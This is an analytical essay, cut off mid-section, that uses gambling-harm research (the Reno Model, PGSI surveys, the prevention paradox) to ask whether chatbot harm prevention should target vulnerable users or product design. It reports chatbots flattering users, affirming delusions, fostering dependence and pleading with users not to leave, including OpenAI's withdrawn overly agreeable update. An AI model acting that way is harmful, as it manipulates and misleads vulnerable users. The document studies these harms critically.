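# Individual vulnerability or product design: what should prevention of chatbot harm target?

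## The two accounts of harm, from gambling to chatbots

A companion chatbot is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some people have come to serious harm while using one. A company or regulator that wants to prevent more harm has two broad options. It can identify and protect the users most at risk, for instance with software that detects signs of distress in conversations. Or it can change the product for everyone, for instance by blocking pleas to stay when users try to log off. A regulator can do some of each, but the emphasis depends on what causes the harm.

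Gambling researchers have argued over the same question for decades. On the vulnerability account, harm falls mainly on people with prior risk factors, such as depression or impulsivity, so prevention should find and protect them. On the product account, features of the product cause harm across all users, so prevention should change the product.

### Companion chatbots and the harms in dispute

Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots made for companionship, and many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT for the same purpose. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein (2026) writes that these systems can all speak in a human voice, remember earlier conversations and talk as if they had needs and desires.

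The companies earn money from subscriptions and, increasingly, from advertising. Bernstein argues that this business model pushes them to keep users on the platform for as long as possible. OpenAI, however, writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not judge success by time spent, and that a short visit is often a sign that the product worked. It does track whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and it hopes that satisfied users will subscribe. A subscription business has less reason than a slot-machine operator to prolong a single session, though it still gains from a user who feels unable to leave.

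Four kinds of harm are in dispute. Emotional dependence means feeling a need for a chatbot and distress when separated from it. Withdrawal from people means time with a chatbot replaces friendships or, in children, the awkward encounters through which they learn to get along with others. A chatbot can also reinforce a delusion by agreeing with a false belief and elaborating on it. The gravest is self-harm, including suicides over which families have sued. The dispute is over how often each harm happens, to whom, and how much of it the chatbot caused. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, so loneliness among heavy users does not show that the chatbots made them lonely.

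### Gambling and the vulnerable person

The American Psychiatric Association first listed pathological gambling as a disorder in 1980 and classed it with disorders of impulse control. In 2013 it renamed the condition gambling disorder and moved it to the addictions. A diagnosis directs attention to a person with symptoms. The central symptom here is impaired control, meaning that the gambler sincerely wants to stop but repeatedly fails. People without this symptom who lose more than they can afford may not qualify for the diagnosis.

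Blaszczynski and Nower (2002), in *A pathways model of problem and pathological gambling*, objected to treating everyone diagnosed with pathological gambling as one kind of patient and proposed three routes into problem gambling. All three begin with access to gambling and involve the same learning process. Wins come at unpredictable intervals and bring excitement, which rewards further play. With repetition, the setting itself begins to arouse the player. Gambling may also relieve anxiety or low mood, which is a second reward. Mistaken beliefs about skill and luck grow stronger, losses mount, and the gambler bets more to win the money back, a pattern known as chasing.

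The routes differ in what the person brings to this process:

- **Behaviourally conditioned gamblers** have no prior psychiatric illness. Conditioning and poor judgement move them between heavy and excessive play, and any depression follows from the losses. Their problems are the mildest, and some return to controlled gambling after brief counselling.
- **Emotionally vulnerable gamblers** were already anxious or depressed, often with a troubled family background and few ways of coping. They gamble to escape or alter their mood, and they need treatment for the underlying trouble as well.
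- **Antisocial impulsivist gamblers** have similar vulnerabilities and are also highly impulsive, with problems such as substance abuse or crime that go beyond gambling. They start young and respond poorly to treatment.

Blaszczynski and Nower called the model preliminary, and some of the evidence behind it came from small studies, including one of 60 male fruit-machine players and another of 115 gamblers. Both sides can draw on the model, because two of its routes begin with a vulnerable person, as the vulnerability account holds, while the first needs little more than an ordinary person and a powerful schedule of rewards. If chatbots have an equivalent of that first route, which is conjecture, screening for prior mental illness would miss the people who follow it.

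In 2004 Blaszczynski and the psychologists Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer published the Reno Model, a framework for responsible gambling. This policy approach relies on informed choice by players and help for the minority with problems. *Extending the RENO Model* (Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues, 2015) repeats their broad definition of responsible gambling, which covers consumer protection, public education and treatment. The model's assumptions are narrower. According to Hancock and Smith (2017) in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)*, it assumes that gambling may harm a small number of players and that programmes should mainly target problem gamblers and groups at high risk. It also assumes that the decision to gamble rests with the individual, who needs to know how the games work, and that policymakers should check that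 protective measures do not spoil recreational players' enjoyment.

### Gambling and the product

The best-known statement of the product-design account is *Addiction by Design* (2012), the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's study of machine gambling in Las Vegas. She described a trance-like "zone" in which players keep playing for its own sake, and she traced it to how manufacturers design the machines. Researchers call such design features structural characteristics. Examples are the speed of play, stake size and near misses, which are losing results that look almost like wins. Fieldwork of this kind can show how a feature affects a player, but not what share of all players it harms.

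Hancock and Smith applied this argument to the Reno Model. They accept that gamblers are responsible for what they do, but argue that some gambling formats, venues and business practices are problems in their own right. Their strongest point, taken from earlier work by O'Connor and Dickerson, is about consent. Informed choice depends on players being able to act on what they know about the odds. If a machine wears down a player's control during the session, information given beforehand does little good. In *Replacing the Reno Model with a Robust Public Health Approach*, a later reply to commentators, Hancock and Smith called for a duty of care on operators and for regulation and research independent of the industry.

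The model's defenders say critics have misread it. In *Gambling Control and Public Health*, Shaffer, Blaszczynski and Ladouceur (2020) replied to public health researchers who had made similar criticisms in *The Lancet*. They pointed out that the Reno Model gives governments the final responsibility for consumer protection and treats information as necessary but not sufficient for an informed choice. They also argued that addiction lies in the relationship between a user and an activity, because if gambling itself were addictive, most gamblers would be addicted, and only about 0.6% are. That figure has held steady in the United States since the 1970s despite a great expansion of gambling, and most people who develop the disorder had other mental health problems first.

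This argument is serious but overstated. A product can raise everyone's risk without addicting most of its users, as alcohol does. The reply also uses the 0.6% figure inconsistently, applying it first to players and then to the whole population, which includes people who never gamble and people who buy an occasional lottery ticket. *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling* (Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues, 2024) estimated that gambling disorder could affect 15.8% of adults who play online casino or slot games and 8.9% of those who bet on sports. These figures do not establish that the products cause the disorder, since people who already have a problem may be drawn to the fastest games. As for the expansion of gambling, Blaszczynski himself had written with Nower in 2002 that surveys linked easier access to a higher incidence of pathological gambling.

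The Lancet Commission, an international group of researchers, supports a public health approach, which tries to reduce harm across the whole population by acting on products, availability and marketing as well as on individuals. It argues that a substantial share of harm falls on people below the threshold for a diagnosis, so a policy built around the disorder would overlook them. When most of the harm falls on the many people at low risk, researchers call this the prevention paradox. The Commission considers population-wide measures the most effective, if governments enforce them consistently. It also considers treatment and other targeted help essential, but its main complaint is that governments have neglected population-wide measures.

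The two camps are closer than their tone implies, since both accept some regulation and some help for individuals. They still disagree about whether governments should wait for more evidence before imposing restrictions. Shaffer and colleagues would wait, because well-meant measures can backfire. For example, a gambler who has to set a loss limit in advance may choose a very high one and then play up to it. Wardle and colleagues think that the evidence already justifies mandatory limits and that delay also harms people.

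### A third position: person and product together

In *Reducing gambling harm requires a balanced focus on commercial factors*, Field and Gaskell (2025) question the choice between the two accounts. Field is a psychologist, and Gaskell leads a gambling clinic in England's National Health Service. Researchers usually describe weak impulse control or hasty decisions as stable traits of people with an addiction. Field and Gaskell suggest that product design may bring out or worsen these weaknesses, so tests of a person's traits would partly measure the product's effects. On this interaction view, harm depends on how particular features affect particular people. Their article is a short commentary with no new data, and they present several claims as predictions for others to test.

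Knowing that vulnerability and design interact is not enough to decide what a regulator should do. Suppose a product has a million users, 20,000 of them vulnerable, and one feature raises the risk of serious harm among those 20,000 from 5% to 15% but has no effect on anyone else. The feature causes 2,000 extra cases. Removing it for everyone would prevent all 2,000. A perfect screen that found the vulnerable users and switched the feature off for them would also prevent all 2,000, and the other 980,000 users would keep it. A screen that found only half of the vulnerable users would prevent 1,000. The decision depends on how good the screen is and how much the feature is worth to the people it does not hurt. Field and Gaskell favor regulation. They want therapists to help clients resist harmful design, but they say patients and clinicians should not have to carry that burden.

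### Who takes which line on chatbots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressed a view close to the vulnerability account in August 2025. OpenAI had just replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users protested the loss of a warmer chatbot. In a post on X that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Altman wrote that most users "can keep a clear line between reality and fiction or role-play" and that "a small percentage cannot". At a dinner with reporters that month, he estimated that "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

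Roytburg reports no definition of "unhealthy" and no method behind the percentage. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, so 1% would have been seven million people and 0.1% would have been 700,000. PC Gamer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says some folk are using AI* quotes Altman calling delusion an extreme case and saying that his main worries were "more subtle", so he did not claim that the small group was the whole problem. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* (2025) identified the "small percentage" with the people who were mourning GPT-4o on Reddit. This confuses grief with delusion, since a person can grieve for a chatbot while knowing that it is software.

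Bernstein focuses on product design. She blames chatbots' humanlike design and their sycophancy (excessive flattery and affirmation), which she says together create emotional dependence. She argues that no company can fix this alone, because users would drift to more engaging rivals, and she wants regulators to treat companion chatbots for children as unsafe products subject to recall. Part of her evidence comes from lawsuits whose causal claims are still allegations. She also takes individual vulnerability into account, since she regards adolescents, especially those with weak social skills, as more susceptible than adults.

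Much of the disagreement between Altman and Bernstein comes from the different harms they have in mind, so both could be right. Altman's "small percentage" refers to people who lose track of what is real, while Bernstein's case rests as much on attachment and the slow loss of social skills, which could affect many people mildly.

Other organisations take positions between these two and beyond them. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), calls companion products "unsafe and defective", above all for young people. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends reducing extreme harms for all users and regulating design features rather than content, while leaving room for users' preferences. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, is nearer to the vulnerability account. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address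 Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another, so parents should have controls they can adjust. It therefore prefers parental controls to a Colorado measure, HB 1263, that forbids chatbots from giving points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage engagement. Unpredictable rewards also drive the conditioning in Blaszczynski and Nower's model, though ITIF does not draw that parallel.

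OpenAI has taken measures that fit each account. In August 2025 the company said it was developing tools to detect emotional distress, which is a way of finding people at risk. On the same day it introduced reminders for users to take a break during long sessions, regardless of their mental health.

### What each account predicts

The two accounts lead to different predictions on four points that researchers can check. The table applies the reasoning of the gambling dispute to chatbots; none of the authors above states the predictions in this form.

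| Question | Vulnerability account | Product account | Interaction view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concentrated is harm? | Mostly in people with prior risk factors | Spread across users, rising with exposure | Concentrated where risky features meet susceptible people |
| Do features affect ordinary users? | Little | Yes, measurably | Somewhat, with much larger effects in some people |
| Does screening find those who later come to harm? | Yes, most of them | No, it misses many | Better when it covers both the person and the pattern of use |
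| Do limits for everyone reduce severe harm? | Little, and at a cost to the majority | Yes, along with milder harm | Yes, mainly among susceptible people |

No single row can settle which account is right. Concentrated harm fits the vulnerability account, but in the invented example above, all of the concentrated harm comes from a feature that the company could remove. An experiment may show that a feature makes ordinary users talk for longer without showing that it harms them. A screen may look accurate because it detects damage that has already begun. Depression among Blaszczynski and Nower's first group of gamblers resulted from gambling, but a questionnaire given after the depression began would record it as a risk factor. A limit can fail because people move to another product, even if the original feature did cause the harm.

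### Where chatbots differ from gambling

Gambling is comparatively easy to study because players' losses are operators' revenue, which appears in their accounts. Wardle and colleagues cite a projection that net losses worldwide will approach $700 billion a year by 2028. Chatbot use leaves no comparable record. Hours of use are a poor substitute, since a long conversation may reflect dependence, enjoyment or work.

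Chatbots may also help some users. Bernstein, a critic of the industry, cites a study in which 3% of participants reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts, and other research that found some advantages in moderate use but more loneliness with heavy, long-term use. Defenders of gambling claim benefits too, and Shaffer, Blaszczynski and Ladouceur point to signs of healthy gambling among older people. The stakes still seem higher for chatbots, because a badly designed limit could cut an isolated person off from something that was helping, while a loss limit deprives an occasional gambler of only a little entertainment.

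The last difference is how quickly the product can be changed. *Blame It on Reno* (2017), a commentary on Hancock and Smith, lists the slow replacement of gambling equipment as one obstacle to reform. OpenAI can alter ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people in a day. In April 2025 it released an update that, by its own admission, made the model too agreeable, and then withdrew it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, liken that year's events at OpenAI to a company turning a dial and unsettling some of its users' minds. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had warned in 2023 that chatbots could trigger delusions in vulnerable people. According to The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*, he saw a sharp rise in reports after the update. The piece cites emails from users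 and families and a jump in monthly views of his article from about 100 to over 1,300. These show growing concern, and perhaps growing harm, but not the number of cases.

Frequent chatbot updates let researchers compare users before and after a change, which is seldom possible with gambling machines, but a finding about one version may not hold for the next. Updates can also cause distress. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, one user wrote on Reddit of having lost "my only friend overnight". OpenAI restored the model within days.

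## Gambling surveys: who is harmed and how harm is spread

Most of the evidence on whether gambling harm falls on a few players or many comes from surveys. Surveys reach people who would never enter a clinic, but their results depend on which questions the researchers ask and how bad a consequence must be to count as a harm.

### What the surveys measure

The most widely used scale is the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). It has nine questions about the past year, such as whether gambling has caused stress or anxiety and whether the person feels guilty about it. Each answer scores from 0 (never) to 3 (almost always). A total of 0 is classed as non-problem gambling, 1 or 2 as low-risk, 3 to 7 as moderate-risk, and 8 or more as problem gambling. Britain's official gambling survey for 2025 put 7.8% of adults in the low-risk group, 3.5% in the moderate-risk group and 2.4% in the problem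 group, according to the trade publication SBC News (2026). The choice of survey makes a large difference. In 2024 the official gambling survey found a problem gambling rate of 2.7%, while the Health Survey for England found 1% using the same nine questions, according to an earlier SBC News report (2026). One possible reason is that people who gamble a lot are more willing to answer a survey about gambling than one about health.

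Browne and Rockloff (2017), in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, point out that the PGSI groups people only by how many symptoms they already have. The name "low-risk" is misleading because it sounds like a forecast. Someone with a long history of depression may be classed as a low-risk gambler, and someone who had no illness before gambling may be classed as a problem gambler. Both sides of the debate sometimes wrongly treat harm among low-risk gamblers as harm among people without prior vulnerabilities.

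A symptom of addiction is not the same as a harm. Feeling driven to win back yesterday's losses is a symptom, while losing the rent money is a harm. A rich gambler may be unable to stop without yet having lost anything that matters, and a gambler in full control can still lose too much in one evening. According to *The association between health-related quality of life and problem gambling severity*, seven of the nine PGSI questions are about consequences and two are about behaviour, namely betting more to get the same excitement and going back to recover losses. Because the scale mixes symptoms and harms, the finding that problem gamblers suffer more harm is partly true by definition. The Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, acknowledges in *Understanding the adverse consequences of gambling* (2025) that the PGSI is often used as a proxy for harm but misses much of it, and has written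 new questions. The same distinction would apply to companion chatbots, where feeling a need for the chatbot is a symptom and losing a friendship is a harm, though these gambling researchers do not discuss them.

To measure harm directly, Browne, Langham and colleagues (2016) listed 72 harms for a study in the Australian state of Victoria. The list runs from reduced savings to bankruptcy and from lost sleep to emergency hospital treatment, and respondents tick the harms their gambling has caused them. The Short Gambling Harms Screen keeps ten of the 72, which its designers chose for how well they statistically separated harmed from unharmed gamblers, without regard to content. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) reports that scores on the short version correlate at 0.94 with scores on the full list.

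Most of the ten items are mild. Nearly everyone with a severe gambling problem has cut into their savings, while only some have lost a job or a marriage, so a mild item can be the better indicator of how serious a person's situation is. It is a poorer guide to how much the event it describes hurt them, and much of the later dispute is about this difference.

### Who develops a gambling problem

There is good evidence that some people are more susceptible to gambling problems than others. Longitudinal studies of young people, which can record a trait before any gambling problem appears, have identified 13 individual risk factors. The strongest were being male, doing badly at school, impulsivity and childhood temperament, though most effects were small, as Browne, Hing and colleagues (2019) note in *A Multivariate Evaluation of 25 Proximal and Distal Risk-Factors for Gambling-Related Harm*.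 Among broad personality traits, neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion) is the best predictor. In *The Association between the Five-factor Model of Personality and Problem Gambling*, a meta-analysis of 20 samples, it accounted for 9.6% of the variation in problem gambling scores, and low conscientiousness accounted for 7.8%.

According to twin studies, genes account for roughly half of the variation in people's liability to gambling disorder. This estimate describes differences between people who live in the same conditions. If every twin in a study lived within walking distance of a slot machine, access to machines could not explain why one twin had a problem and another did not, even if the machines had harmed many of them.

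Mental illness and substance use are also associated with gambling problems. Researchers pooled 104 surveys of the general adult population to compare 57 possible risk factors, counting anyone at or above the moderate-risk threshold as a case. For each factor, they calculated an odds ratio, the odds of a gambling problem among people with the factor divided by the odds among people without it. A ratio of 1 means no association. The odds ratio was 3.29 for depression, 3.76 for anxiety and 4.66 for problems with alcohol or drugs. It was about 2 for being male and for being under 30. Internet gambling had the highest ratio, 7.59, followed by slot machines outside casinos at 7.20. Weekly lotteries had a weak association, at 1.36.

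What people play therefore predicts gambling problems better than who they are, at least in these unadjusted figures. This is weaker support for the product account than it appears, because the surveys measured people at only one point in time and the problem may have come before the choice of game. Some surveys also compared people with gambling problems with the whole population, including people who never gamble. Since non-gamblers cannot have a gambling problem, including them would inflate the odds ratio for any form of gambling. That includes lotteries, however, so it cannot explain the gap between lotteries and slot machines.

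Some of a group's apparent vulnerability to gambling harm may come from greater exposure to gambling. Raybould, Larkin and Tunney reviewed 59 studies in *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?* (2021). Several found more harm among men, but in one of these the difference between men and women was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how often people gambled and how much they spent.

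Most cases can occur outside the vulnerable group even when a risk factor is strong. In the pooled surveys, people with any mental health problem were about three times as likely as others to have a gambling problem. If a fifth of adults had a mental health problem, they would account for about 43% of gambling problems. A programme that reached all of these people but nobody else would miss the other 57%.

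### The prevention paradox

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox in 1981, in an article on heart disease prevention. Most cases come from the many people at low risk, so a measure covering everyone may prevent a great deal of disease. But it may do almost nothing for any one person, so few people have a reason to support it. Alcohol researchers found the same pattern among adolescents, with the 90% who drank least accounting for most alcohol-related problems.

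In the Victorian study, Browne, Langham and colleagues calculated that low-risk gamblers accounted for 50.24% of the years of healthy life that Victorians lost to gambling. They did not mention the prevention paradox, and gambling researchers seldom considered it until the psychologists Delfabbro and King (2017) questioned whether it applied to gambling in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*. Browne and Rockloff (2018) tested the paradox one harm at a time in *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox*. They surveyed 1,524 people online who had recently gambled on something other than a lottery, and weighted the answers to match the known rate of gambling problems in Victoria. For most of the 72 harms, most cases came from people outside the problem-gambling group. These included serious harms such as losing a job, the end of a relationship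 and domestic violence, although some rare and severe harms were exceptions.

That result needs qualifying because "outside the problem group" includes moderate-risk gamblers, who can have quite a few symptoms, and because estimates of rare events in a very large group are sensitive to small errors. Browne and colleagues' 2021 review cites a survey of Indigenous Australians in which 0.3% of non-problem gamblers and 21.5% of problem gamblers reported a separation or divorce because of gambling. In a town with 600 non-problem gamblers and seven problem gamblers, those rates would produce about 1.8 separations in the large group and 1.5 in the small one. The paradox holds in this example, but it would disappear if one of the 600 had reported a separation by mistake.

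Blackman and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, estimated harm without using a list of harms. They compared the personal wellbeing of each PGSI group with that of non-problem gamblers and multiplied the gap by the size of the group. By this calculation, low-risk gamblers bore 46.2% of the harm, moderate-risk gamblers 38.5% and problem gamblers 15.3%. The weakness of this method is that wellbeing also depends on the rest of a person's life. If depressed people are more likely to gamble, some of the gap in wellbeing existed before they gambled, as the vulnerability account would predict.

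Surveys elsewhere found a similar pattern. In Massachusetts, the three less severe groups reported 72.9% of all harms. In Japan, gamblers in the no-risk and low-risk groups made up over 60% of those harmed, according to *National burden of gambling in Japan*. The Gambling Commission considers its 2025 survey of 20,775 British adults consistent with the paradox. But the Massachusetts count gives a smaller entertainment budget the same weight as a bankruptcy, and the Japanese count treats everyone with any harm alike. Both are good evidence that many people notice some harm from gambling, but only weak evidence about which groups bear most of the suffering.

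### Which harms should count

Delfabbro and King objected that the early studies had set the threshold for harm too low, misclassified some low-risk gamblers and confused behaviour with its consequences. They also criticised yes-or-no scoring, because a man who misses work every week gets the same score as a man who missed it once. Their main point is that a researcher who sets a low enough threshold will always find the paradox. If "spent money that could have gone on something else" is a harm, every gambler who loses is harmed, and most of the harm will fall on whichever group is largest.

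In *Opportunity Cost and Gambling*, Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2020) argued that eight items on the Victorian list are close to ordinary consumer choices. In the Victorian data, 21.0% of low-risk gamblers reported reduced savings and 19.7% reported spending less on other recreation, but a football supporter who buys a season ticket could report the same. Other items involve neglect of something important, such as paying bills late, which 1.9% of low-risk gamblers reported. The clearest harms make another part of life worse, and these were also uncommon. Among low-risk gamblers, 3.2% reported more conflict in a relationship and 1.3% lost sleep from worry about gambling. Six of the ten items that low-risk gamblers reported most often were in the consumer-choice category. Delfabbro and colleagues would keep such items but count reduced savings, for example, only when the person rates it as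 at least a moderate problem.

Browne and Rockloff replied in 2017 that the threshold objection assumes a person is either harmed or not, whereas their method treats harm as a matter of degree. Raters judged how much worse a gambler's life was overall and could answer "not at all", so trivial items should have added little. Later research on 1,742 people in Victoria gave this reply some support. Those who ticked any of five disputed items had lower wellbeing and more distress, while gamblers who reported no harm were no worse off than non-gamblers. This makes it hard to dismiss the mild items as meaningless, but it does not show that the reduced savings caused the distress, because people who are already short of money are more likely to notice a loss.

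Delfabbro also doubts that small harms should be added up at all. In IAGR's *Understanding Gambling Harm*, written for an association of gambling regulators, he imagines 50 people with one unit of harm each and three people with eight units each. The totals are 50 and 24, so the mild cases "outweigh" the severe ones. He compares this to setting 50 sneezes against one case of flu. In Tasmania, the same arithmetic assigned more harm to recreational gamblers, who had no PGSI symptoms, than to moderate-risk and problem gamblers combined, and he thinks this result shows that the method is absurd. Browne and Rockloff answer that the World Health Organization compares hundreds of conditions on a single scale, and that anyone who rejects this must also give up measuring the total burden of any illness. That is a fair reply, but a regulator who accepts the scale can still decide that preventing one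 bankruptcy matters more than sparing many people a small regret, a judgement that surveys cannot settle.

The two sides agree more closely about severe harm. In a New South Wales survey of 21 moderate and severe harms, problem gamblers accounted for about half of the total, and Delfabbro notes that moderate-risk gamblers accounted for much of the rest. A Finnish analysis found that most financial, emotional and work-related harms occurred among people whose control over their gambling was less impaired, while most harms to health and relationships, and most crime and other deviant behaviour, occurred among people whose control was more impaired. One study in Raybould and colleagues' review found crime only among people with high severity scores. Severe harms are therefore much more concentrated than harm in general. This supports the vulnerability account, provided that the people who suffer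 severe harms were vulnerable before they began to gamble.

### Calculating the burden

To compare mild and severe cases on one scale, researchers need a number for how much worse life is in each PGSI group. Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2017) turned gamblers' reports of harm into 798 short descriptions. A general panel of 786 people and 51 experts then judged them, partly by time trade-off, in which raters say how much of a span of life they would give up to be free of the problems described. Someone who would give up 4.4 years out of ten rates the loss at 0.44. The published figures are 0.13 for low-risk gamblers (0.14 in the original paper), 0.29 for moderate-risk gamblers and 0.44 for problem gamblers.

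In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults, 70 are low-risk gamblers, 25 are moderate-risk gamblers and 7 are problem gamblers. In one year, the low-risk group loses 70 × 0.13 = 9.1 years of healthy life, the moderate-risk group 25 × 0.29 = 7.25 and the problem group 7 × 0.44 = 3.08. Problem gamblers account for about 16% of the total loss of 19.43 years. If Delfabbro is right that low-risk gamblers suffer little real harm, their loss can be set to zero, which raises problem gamblers' share of the total to about 30%.

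The table repeats the calculation with real survey figures. The Australian figures are for 2015 and come from *A mapping review of research on gambling harm in three regulatory environments* (Baxter, Hilbrecht and Wheaton, 2019). The British figures are the 2025 ones given earlier. None of these sources combines the figures in this way.

| Adults per 1,000 (low-risk / moderate-risk / problem) | Problem gamblers' share of the burden | Their share if low-risk loss is zero |
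|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 70 / 25 / 7 | 16% | 30% |
| Australia 2015: 42 / 26 / 11 | 27% | 39% |
| Britain 2025: 78 / 35 / 24 | 34% | 51% |

The familiar figure of about 15% depends on how many problem gamblers a survey finds for each low-risk gambler, and that ratio can differ between surveys in the same country. Problem gamblers account for more than half of the burden only in the British figures, and only if low-risk gamblers suffer no harm.

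The average loss of 0.13 for low-risk gamblers seems too high. In a survey of 7,626 Victorians, only 29.2% of low-risk gamblers reported any of the ten harms on the short screen. If the others had lost nothing, that 29.2% would have to lose about 0.45 each, as much as a typical problem gambler, for the average to reach 0.13. Some of the others probably did lose something, because the short screen omits 62 of the harms on the full list, but they are unlikely to have lost much. Average scores from Tasmania also suggest a lower figure. Low-risk gamblers there reported 0.59 harms each, moderate-risk gamblers 2.16 and problem gamblers 5.57. If these averages replace the published losses, problem gamblers account for 29% of the total harm in the assumed population, almost the same share as when low-risk gamblers are left out.

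Moderate-risk gamblers affect the result more than the argument about low-risk gamblers suggests. With the low-risk group excluded, they carry 70% of the burden in the assumed population. Problem gamblers would carry half only if the moderate-risk loss fell from 0.29 to about 0.12. Delfabbro does not propose that reduction, and his working hypothesis is that moderate-risk and problem gamblers together bear the main burden. On either side's figures, a policy that reached only problem gamblers would probably miss a large part of the harm.

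The published estimates of loss have other gaps. In 2021 Browne and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet separated the effect of gambling from that of conditions that often accompany it, such as alcohol misuse. Browne, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility*, began to do this by weighting 2,603 cases so that the harmed and unharmed gamblers had similar risk factors. The estimates also leave out the pleasure people get from gambling, which Browne and Rockloff called an important omission. This matters most for low-risk gamblers, whose losses are so small that enjoyment could cancel them.

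People also move between groups. The Australian National University's *Harm profiles associated with low risk gambling* (2023) describes low-risk gambling as the least stable PGSI category, with people more likely to move to a less severe level than to a more severe one. Since most low-risk gamblers are not on their way to becoming problem gamblers, the case for helping them rests mainly on the harm they suffer now, as Browne and Rockloff argued.

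### Spending, risk curves and total consumption

Other researchers start from how much people gamble. The total consumption model, which the French researcher Sully Ledermann developed for alcohol in the 1950s, is based on the observation that consumption is distributed similarly in almost every population, with many light users and a long tail of heavy ones. When the average rises, the tail lengthens and more people cross into excessive use. An extended version predicts that total consumption and total harm rise and fall together. Markham, Young and colleagues (2017) write in *A meta-regression analysis of 41 Australian problem gambling prevalence estimates* that the model implies governments would best prevent harm by reducing everyone's gambling, not just that of people who gamble to excess.

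Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow (2023) reviewed the evidence in *Gambling consumption and harm*. An earlier review by Rossow had found 12 relevant studies, all but one of which supported the model. Most of this support is a correlation between average gambling and the rate of problem gambling. Some correlation is inevitable because problem gamblers' heavy spending raises the average. Changes in supply, such as Norway's restrictions on slot machines (covered below), offer a better test. Kesaite and colleagues also mention a rival theory of adaptation, in which harm rises when a new form of gambling arrives and then declines as people get used to it.

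The model does not show which gamblers suffer the harm. To find out, researchers plot a risk curve, which shows how the probability of harm changes with the amount a person gambles. On a linear curve, each extra pound adds the same risk. An r-shaped curve climbs quickly at low levels and then flattens or falls, so moderate gamblers already face much of the risk. An exponential curve stays low for most people and then climbs steeply.

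Kesaite and colleagues found seven studies of risk curves. Five reported mostly exponential curves, but some of these treated broad categories of gambling as if they were evenly spaced. If risk rose by one percentage point for every 50 sessions a year, monthly gamblers would have a risk of 0.24%, weekly gamblers 1.04% and daily gamblers 7.3%. Plotted at equal distances, those three points would curve steeply upward, although the underlying relationship is a straight line. The two studies that used continuous or rescaled measures did not find exponential curves. One found linear curves in Tasmania, and the other found linear or r-shaped curves across Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway. The four-country study's statistical method reduced the influence of extreme cases, which may have flattened the top of the curve.

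Spending is far more concentrated than participation. In a Finnish study, half of all the money came from the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most. Problem gamblers made up 2.8% of the sample and contributed 18.8% of the money. The two groups overlapped only in part, with 46% of problem gamblers among the top spenders and 29% of top spenders meeting the survey's definition of problem gambling. High spending therefore suggests a problem but does not establish one. Lottery spending is the least concentrated, while over 70% of online casino revenue came from people with gambling problems, according to account records.

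If the curve were linear, with harm rising in exact proportion to money spent, the Finnish 4.2% who provided half of the money would also suffer half of the harm. Light gamblers would therefore not necessarily bear most of the harm, but a pound less spent by anyone would prevent the same amount of it. This favours measures that reduce gambling at every level, such as fewer machines. An r-shaped curve would strengthen the case for such measures, because getting a heavy gambler to cut back from extreme to high spending would bring little benefit. An exponential curve would favour measures aimed at the heaviest gamblers, since they would account for most of the harm.

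Moore (2026), in *The association between gambling frequency and risk of harm*, used British health surveys to model how much a general reduction in gambling might achieve. If people who gambled at least twice a week cut back to guideline levels, the model estimated that about 10% of them would move from a higher PGSI category to the no-risk group. This assumes that frequency causes the symptoms, whereas some people gamble often because they already have a problem. Kesaite and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because all of it came from high-income countries and most of the datasets were more than two decades old, from before online gambling took its present form.

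A policy can focus on heavy gamblers without identifying them in advance. A loss limit that applies to everyone will stop the heaviest losers but rarely affect a person who bets a few pounds a week. Kesaite and colleagues compare strict mandatory limits of this kind to Sweden's individual alcohol rations, in force from 1919 to 1955. Under rationing, total drinking could vary considerably while excessive drinking changed much less.

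## Chatbot surveys and usage records

Gambling researchers disagree about how to weigh mild harms against severe ones, but they have population surveys that count both. Researchers studying companion chatbots don't have such surveys yet. OpenAI has counted worrying conversations without asking users how their lives are going, and academics who did ask had no reliable way to tell what the chatbot contributed.

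### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI published figures from its own traffic in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), two months after Altman estimated that "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT. Staff defined worrying conversations, outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and the company estimated how many people's messages matched them in a given week. For emotional reliance, it looked for signs of an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, obligations or the user's well-being.

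| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, if 800 million use ChatGPT each week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes vaguer signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

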